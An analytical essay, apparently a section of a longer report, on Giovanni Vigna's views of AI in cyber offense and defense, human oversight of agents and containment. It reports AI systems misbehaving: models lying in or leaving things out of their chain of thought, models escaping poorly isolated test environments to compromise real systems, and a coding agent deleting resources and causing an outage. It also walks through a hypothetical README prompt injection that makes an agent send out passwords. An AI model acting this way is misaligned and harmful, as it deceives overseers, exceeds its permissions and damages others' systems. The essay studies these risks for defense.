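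Some researchers argued in 2026 that defenders must build offensive agents themselves. One reason to agree is that a defender who can't reproduce an attack has trouble knowing whether a patch stops it, which is why ARTIPHISHELL had one agent try to break another's patches. Another is that attackers will build such agents anyway, so a defender who doesn't build them misses what they could teach and doesn't stop attackers from learning it.

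Neither reason shows that publishing the agents helps defenders on balance. An attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day, while the defender has to get a patch written, accepted and installed. The case for offensive agents is therefore strongest when developers run them on their own code before releasing it, because they can fix flaws without any of the delays behind the 12 percent figure. The case is weaker for a public tool that anyone can run on software already in use, because whoever acts faster benefits.

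### Memory bugs for machines, logic bugs for people

On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, Vigna predicted that LLMs will take over both attacking and patching memory bugs, such as buffer overflows, "in their own little world." He expects human hackers to move to logic bugs, which are flaws in the design itself.

Vigna began with the code that LLMs write. Many websites build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. In SQL injection, an attacker types text that the database runs as part of the command, so a search for one customer's record might return everyone's. Programmers can prevent this with a prepared statement, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. Vigna expects LLMs to use prepared statements routinely, and he thinks they will usually connect a login system to a database better than most people do.

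Gary McGraw replied, "I wish you were right," and said he would believe it when he saw it. His doubt had some support at the time. A January 2025 commentary by Thorsten Holz, cited in the National Academies report, describes unsafe code in its title as a hurdle that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, must still clear. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, but even if every new program is free of SQL injection, companies will be running older ones for years.

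Vigna's example of a logic bug was a contract renewal process that is itself broken. He did not explain how it was broken. In a hypothetical case, a company takes 5 percent off a customer's price whenever the customer starts a renewal, and forgets to restore the price if the customer cancels. A customer who starts and cancels ten times would pay about 60 percent of the original price. A fuzzer would not report a problem because nothing crashes.

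LLMs may make such mistakes more common because they readily build what people ask for. Vigna imagined someone asking for a social network where users share the secret words that protect their cryptocurrency wallets, and an LLM agreeing to build it. Even if the code had no memory bugs or SQL injection vulnerabilities, anyone who read the posts could empty the wallets.

Part of the forecast could also come true if the industry rebuilt its software in safer programming languages. According to AFCEA, Alex Stamos warned at the 2026 RSA conference that software written in languages that allow memory bugs might not be secure at all against superintelligent bug finders, so the industry would have to rebuild much of its basic infrastructure. Using safer languages would eliminate most memory bugs, and logic bugs would make up more of those that remained. The two LLMs in Vigna's picture would then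 have far fewer bugs to compete over.

### Whether models already find logic bugs

The forecast is less convincing if it means that only people will find logic bugs. In July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, described how Anthropic researchers used the model Claude Mythos to discover mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. A program that implements a cipher perfectly is still insecure if the cipher's mathematics is weak. Such weaknesses are much closer to logic bugs than to buffer overflows, and finding them required reasoning about the design.

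However, cryptographers state exactly what a cipher is supposed to prevent, such as reading a message without the key, so a model can check whether it has succeeded. The company in the renewal example may never have written down that customers shouldn't earn discounts by canceling. The cryptography results show that models can find design flaws when the design's purpose is explicit, but they are weaker evidence that models can do so when they have to work out the purpose themselves.

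An early version of Claude Mythos helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), while an earlier test with Claude Opus had found 22. These totals don't show how many of the flaws were logic bugs, so the increase doesn't settle the matter.

Models can also guess many purposes that nobody has written down. An LLM trained on descriptions of ordinary business contracts could guess, as could a person familiar with them, that repeated cancellations should not lower the price. People are more likely to keep an advantage over models when a flaw depends on an organization's unusual rules or private aims. But a human attacker from outside wouldn't know those either, so mainly insiders would have this advantage.

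Vigna's expectations about progress make it harder to believe that some of this work will always need humans. If the power of LLMs really doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Their understanding of what people want might not improve as much, but he gave no reason to think it would stop improving. His forecast of how humans and AI will divide the work is more plausible for the next few years than as a permanent arrangement.

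### Asking developers what they meant

Vigna wants to explore having an LLM question developers about their intent, which he hopes would at least reduce the number of logic bugs. He told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that nobody writes requirements or design documents, because everyone wants to get on with the code. An LLM could instead detect that calling two functions in a different order would change the result, ask the developer which result was intended, and compare the answer with the code.

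In the renewal example, the LLM might prompt the developer to say whether a customer who cancels should keep the discount. The developer would probably say no, and the flaw would be gone before anyone could exploit it. McGraw liked the idea but doubted it would be easy. He said that intention and intuition are human qualities that AI researchers have never understood very well, so drawing them out takes work. Vigna agreed, and later said that the technology was not yet good enough.

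Choosing the questions would be difficult. Six steps can occur in 720 different orders, and no developer will answer a question about each. The LLM would have to recognize the few orders that might matter, which requires some understanding of what the program is for. Developers who skip design documents might also approve whatever the LLM suggests so they can get back to work. Asking about intent can reveal a mismatch between the plan and the code, but it doesn't reveal that the plan is bad. The person who wanted a social network for wallet passwords would confirm that this was the plan, and someone else, or an LLM, would have to object to it.

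If the method worked, it could help defenders more than attackers, although Vigna did not make this argument. An attacker could have an LLM ask the same questions about a finished program but would have to guess the answers from the program's behavior, while the developer can supply them. The developer can also fix a flaw before release, when no installed copies need updating.

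## Human oversight of agents, and agents as targets

Having an LLM question developers would keep people involved in writing software. Vigna's view of what people should do once agents are running is less clear, because two of his statements appear to conflict. In a spring 2024 UC Santa Barbara newsletter article, *New ACTION Institute Teams Humans and AI to Fight Cyberattacks*, he said he didn't want AI making decisions that could cause harm. He wanted a human in the loop, but in an "efficient, targeted way" that made good use of the person's abilities. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, he said that autonomous systems were "where my real interest is," because taking the human out gets to the core of what software can achieve.

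The newsletter shares several quotations with the university's fall 2023 magazine, so the first remark may predate the newsletter by a few months.

### Contests and live networks

Vigna has not explained the difference. Judging from context, the most likely explanation is that the earlier remark was about agents that protect real organizations, while the later one was about research and contests. His example on the podcast was the capture-the-flag contest. Removing people from a contest is a way to measure the software, and it does not imply anything about who should control a hospital's network.

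Some of the evidence doesn't fit. Just before the remark, Vigna said that autonomous systems were solving the defender's problem of scale, which is a claim about real networks. In the ACTION Institute's report on ARTIPHISHELL's performance in the AIxCC final, he spoke of moving "toward truly intelligent, autonomous security agents" to secure the world's software supply chain. The institute's early publicity also varied on whether agents or people would act. At the launch in May 2023, Fernandez wrote that the agents would respond to attacks and carry out the recovery. A few months later, UC Santa Barbara's *Hespanha* (2023) described agents that would "suggest" a remedy after a breach.

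A distinction based on consequences fits his statements somewhat better. A system that searches source code can run unattended for a week without hurting anyone, because it proposes patches that a maintainer can reject. An agent that disconnects a power plant's control computer affects the plant immediately. Vigna could want full autonomy for the search and human approval for the disconnection without contradicting himself, although he has not put it that way.

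He also seems to regard some of the human role as temporary. He said on the podcast that "we're not there yet" on capturing developers' intent, which leaves open the possibility that machines will eventually do it.

### What untrained helpers added in 2017

Vigna has helped measure what people can add to a cyber reasoning system. After the Cyber Grand Challenge, some of the autonomous systems entered a DEF CON contest that included human teams. The systems had trouble with programs whose logic they could not work out, but did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), which Vigna co-wrote, followed up on this observation with an experiment.

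HaCRS, a modified version of Mechanical Phish, reversed the usual arrangement in which an expert runs the tools. The system ran the analysis and sent people small tasks when it got stuck. One example in the paper is a game like rock-paper-scissors. The worker sees a record of earlier games and a list of messages the program has not yet printed, then tries to make the program run code that hasn't run yet. A person who sees "YOU WIN" on the list will try to win. Symbolic execution can only try to change the outcome of individual checks in the code, because it has no representation of winning.

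The team used 85 CGC programs that a person could operate by typing text. It hired just over 300 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and did not require them to know computer science. Five computer science students who were unfamiliar with program analysis also took part. The team spent about $2,000 on the online workers across all its experiments.

| Source of inputs | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
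|---|---|---|
| Online workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Online workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

With people's help, the full system found bugs in 56 programs, up from 36. On their own, people reached slightly more code than the fuzzer but crashed almost none of the programs, probably because they used them more or less as intended. The fuzzer could then mutate their sensible inputs into harmful ones. In a program for ordering pizza, for example, people knew to choose a crust before the cheese and toppings, and they reached 52 percent of the code, while the automated tools reached 19 percent.

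The result is weaker evidence about what people would add today, because the programs were small and the team had picked ones that people could operate. More importantly, an LLM can also supply everyday knowledge, such as how to order a pizza. In ARTIPHISHELL, an LLM wrote rules for valid input that helped the fuzzer get deeper into a program, which is close to what the online workers did in 2017.

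The helpers also did not supervise anything. The computer assigned their tasks and evaluated their answers, and they could not overrule it. The person Vigna described in 2024 makes decisions, a different job for which 300 strangers on the internet would be a poor choice. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggested that people might also help verify machine-written patches, which would be closer to supervision, but left that for later work.

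### Reading an agent's messages

To supervise an agent, a person needs to know what it is doing and why. On the podcast, McGraw asked Vigna about mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal calculations. Vigna called the field very important but said he doesn't work on it and tends to treat LLMs as black boxes. He expects explanations to come from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and from the messages between the model and its tools.

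An analyst can read that an agent searched the login records, found a visit from an unfamiliar address and locked the account. Nobody could learn that from billions of weights without much better methods for interpreting them.

McGraw objected that the approach works "unless it's just lying" in the chain of thought to mislead the reader. Vigna agreed and called this a new challenge. People may rely more and more on a helpful assistant, he said, "but now this guy might gaslight you." In the film that gave gaslighting its name, he recalled, a husband makes his wife doubt her sanity by dimming the lights and denying it, and she learns the truth when a guest sees the lights flicker too. Vigna asked who the guest would be for someone misled by an LLM. They did not settle whether the answer would require looking inside the model after all.

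A model's written reasoning can also leave out what led to its answer, such as a shortcut it took. This omission misinforms the reader, though it is not the same as lying.

Of the two records Vigna mentioned, the chain of thought is easier to falsify than the log of tool commands, because the model writes the former itself, while ordinary software can record the latter. If an agent writes that it only read a file, but the log contains a command to delete it, the analyst can trust the log. A log that the agent cannot edit could therefore be used to check what the agent did. It is less useful for finding out why the agent did it, or for noticing that the agent deliberately ignored an intruder, since doing nothing leaves little to log.

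Vigna sounded more confident in 2023, when he told KEYT about AI, "We know how it operates, and we know what it does." He had acknowledged that AI made some people uneasy, and was reassuring a local television audience by comparing it to other tools. He had just mentioned that firewalls and intrusion detection systems already used AI, and his assurance is more reasonable for those systems. For LLMs, it conflicts with the 2026 National Academies report, in which he and his co-authors wrote that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behavior and that even experts may not be able to fully predict or explain what it does. Engineers know how an LLM computes its next word, but an analyst can't use that knowledge to predict whether an agent will lock the right account.

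### Confused deputies

A legitimate agent can also do harm if someone else gives it instructions. McGraw described attacks in which an authorized agent uses valid credentials to do permitted things that are "just a little bit weird," and asked what would happen with a swarm of such agents. Vigna answered, "I think we're in trouble for sure," and called them a swarm of "confused deputies." A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

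Vigna's example was the README, a text file that describes a software package. Programmers used to write READMEs for people, but now agents read them too. In a hypothetical case, a company lets its coding agent install packages and read the settings it needs for testing, including passwords. An attacker publishes a useful package whose README tells AI agents to send their settings to an outside address, supposedly to check compatibility. A programmer would probably find this odd, but an agent might comply. The company's access controls might not stop it, because they check only who is acting, and the agent is allowed to read the settings and use the internet even when it is following an attacker's instructions.

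This is what Vigna meant when he said that "the new source code is English." If an agent acts on sentences, anyone who can get it to read one can try to program it. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, explain that LLMs process text both as information and as possible instructions. SQL injection also depends on data being treated as instructions, but programmers can prevent it with prepared statements. LLMs have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text.

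The comparison with source code is limited because a conventional program usually does the same thing each time it runs, while an LLM may obey a planted sentence one time and ignore it the next. This makes attacks unreliable, but it also means that defenders can't show an agent is safe by testing it a few times. Text can also keep an agent from doing its job. Vigna said that misleading comments in the iCTF's code kept some models from reporting flaws.

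Defensive agents are especially exposed because they mostly read what attackers write. Vigna wants them to collect intelligence from online forums, where criminals can also post. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers could put malicious prompts in phishing emails to manipulate the agents that monitor email. In the fictional attack on New Esperanza, an agent searching underground forums for stolen passwords would read pages that its opponents control.

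A partial remedy is to have one program read the forum and pass only specific facts, such as an internet address, to the agent that acts. An address in a fixed format has no room for an instruction. The National Academies report also recommends separating data collection from reasoning, but to let defenses improve along with AI rather than to protect against planted instructions. A false fact could still do damage. If criminals post the address of a hospital's blood supplier as a source of malware, an agent may block the supplier.

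The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, goes much further and advises against using agents in cyber defense at all. It opposes agents that take in untrusted data if they can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if their output informs security-critical decisions. That would rule out most of what the ACTION Institute plans, including an agent that only advises a human analyst. AI Now also considers human oversight insufficient, because people tend to trust automated advice and grow tired of approving requests.

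Vigna and his co-authors reach the opposite conclusion in the National Academies report, though they too warn that attackers could exploit automated decisions. They argue that organizations without AI defenses would face attacks on a scale that people cannot handle. The disagreement is about whether an agent that attackers can sometimes mislead is worse than an analyst who can't keep up. The agent is probably the better choice for reading a million log entries a day, but the AI Now Institute's advice is harder to dismiss when the task is controlling a dam.

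### AI models that escaped containment

In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They wrote that several organizations had disclosed security failures in which AI models got out of poorly isolated environments and compromised other organizations' systems. This could happen if, for example, testers told a model that its target was a simulated company, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. The model might then break into a real company's systems while carrying out the test.

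Such a model would not be a confused deputy in the usual sense, because the false statement would come from the testers and no attacker would have planted instructions. The case still fits Vigna's comparison with source code, since a wrong sentence in the setup would have consequences like those of a bug. Better judgment by the model or a better barrier around it might limit the damage, and the scientists want both improved.

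The failures that organizations have disclosed also make it harder to separate autonomous research from supervised deployment. Taking people out of a contest is safe only if the contest can't affect anyone outside it. Vigna's plan to read agents' messages could help prevent a break-in only if a person or program read them during the test, since reading them afterward would only help explain what happened.

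The scientists asked organizations that develop, deploy or test AI models with hacking abilities to adopt strong containment immediately. They want the initial default to be airgapping, which means disconnecting the models from the internet. They also want an international body to set standards for looser containment and track containment failures. Organizations would have to report these failures, which would eventually become public.

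Airgapping would suit a system like ARTIPHISHELL fairly well if its LLM ran inside the same closed network, but it would not suit agents that read online forums or warn their counterparts at another campus. For models that stay connected, the scientists ask organizations to limit the permitted actions according to how well anyone can predict the model's behavior, and at present nobody can predict it very well. Vigna's call for human approval is compatible with this kind of containment, which restricts what an agent can do when nobody is watching, but approval works only if the agent has to stop and ask for it.

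### Which actions need approval

Vigna has not specified which actions an agent should have to ask a human about. The term "human-in-the-loop" is vague enough that the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, recommended that agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set expectations for what it means in practice.

His words "efficient" and "targeted" imply that people should review only some decisions. If a company's agents propose 600 actions a day and each takes a person five minutes to check, checking them all would take 50 hours of work a day, while checking one in twenty would take two and a half. But something has to select those actions, and if the agent does it, an attacker who has misled the agent about an action may also mislead it about whether the action is dangerous.

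His colleague Ambuj Singh, a computer scientist who helps lead the institute, suggested more concretely to Fernandez in 2023 that an AI system could present a human expert with options and the risks and rewards of each. The expert would decide faster but would depend on the system to describe the risks correctly. Vigna told KEYT he hoped that within five to ten years people would be able to direct agents much as they direct each other. Giving directions in advance avoids the delay of approving every step, but the person has to anticipate what might go wrong.

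The delay matters because attacks can move quickly, which is why Vigna turned to automation. If malware reaches another machine every thirty seconds, it will reach twenty more while an analyst spends ten minutes deciding whether to isolate the first. Kevin Mandia told Axios in February 2026 that within five years AI agents would handle both offense and defense "with not a lot of humans in either loop." Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, warned against removing people completely, because defenders must be able to trace each decision to someone accountable and learn the reasons for it. Axios also cited a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent had caused a 13-hour outage in part of Amazon's cloud service after deciding to delete and recreate something.

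One possible rule would let agents take reversible steps immediately, such as isolating an infected laptop, but make them ask before irreversible ones, such as deleting a system. Vigna's own example from 2023 would not require approval under this rule. He worried about an agent wrongly cutting off a computer's internet connection, and he wanted a person involved even though someone can usually restore the connection in minutes. Requiring approval for that step would slow down one of the main ways to stop malware from spreading. Yet his caution makes sense for some machines, because a hospital can reconnect a monitoring system quickly and still miss a patient's heart stopping while it was offline. The rule would have to depend on the machine as well as the action, and someone at the hospital would have to keep it up to date.
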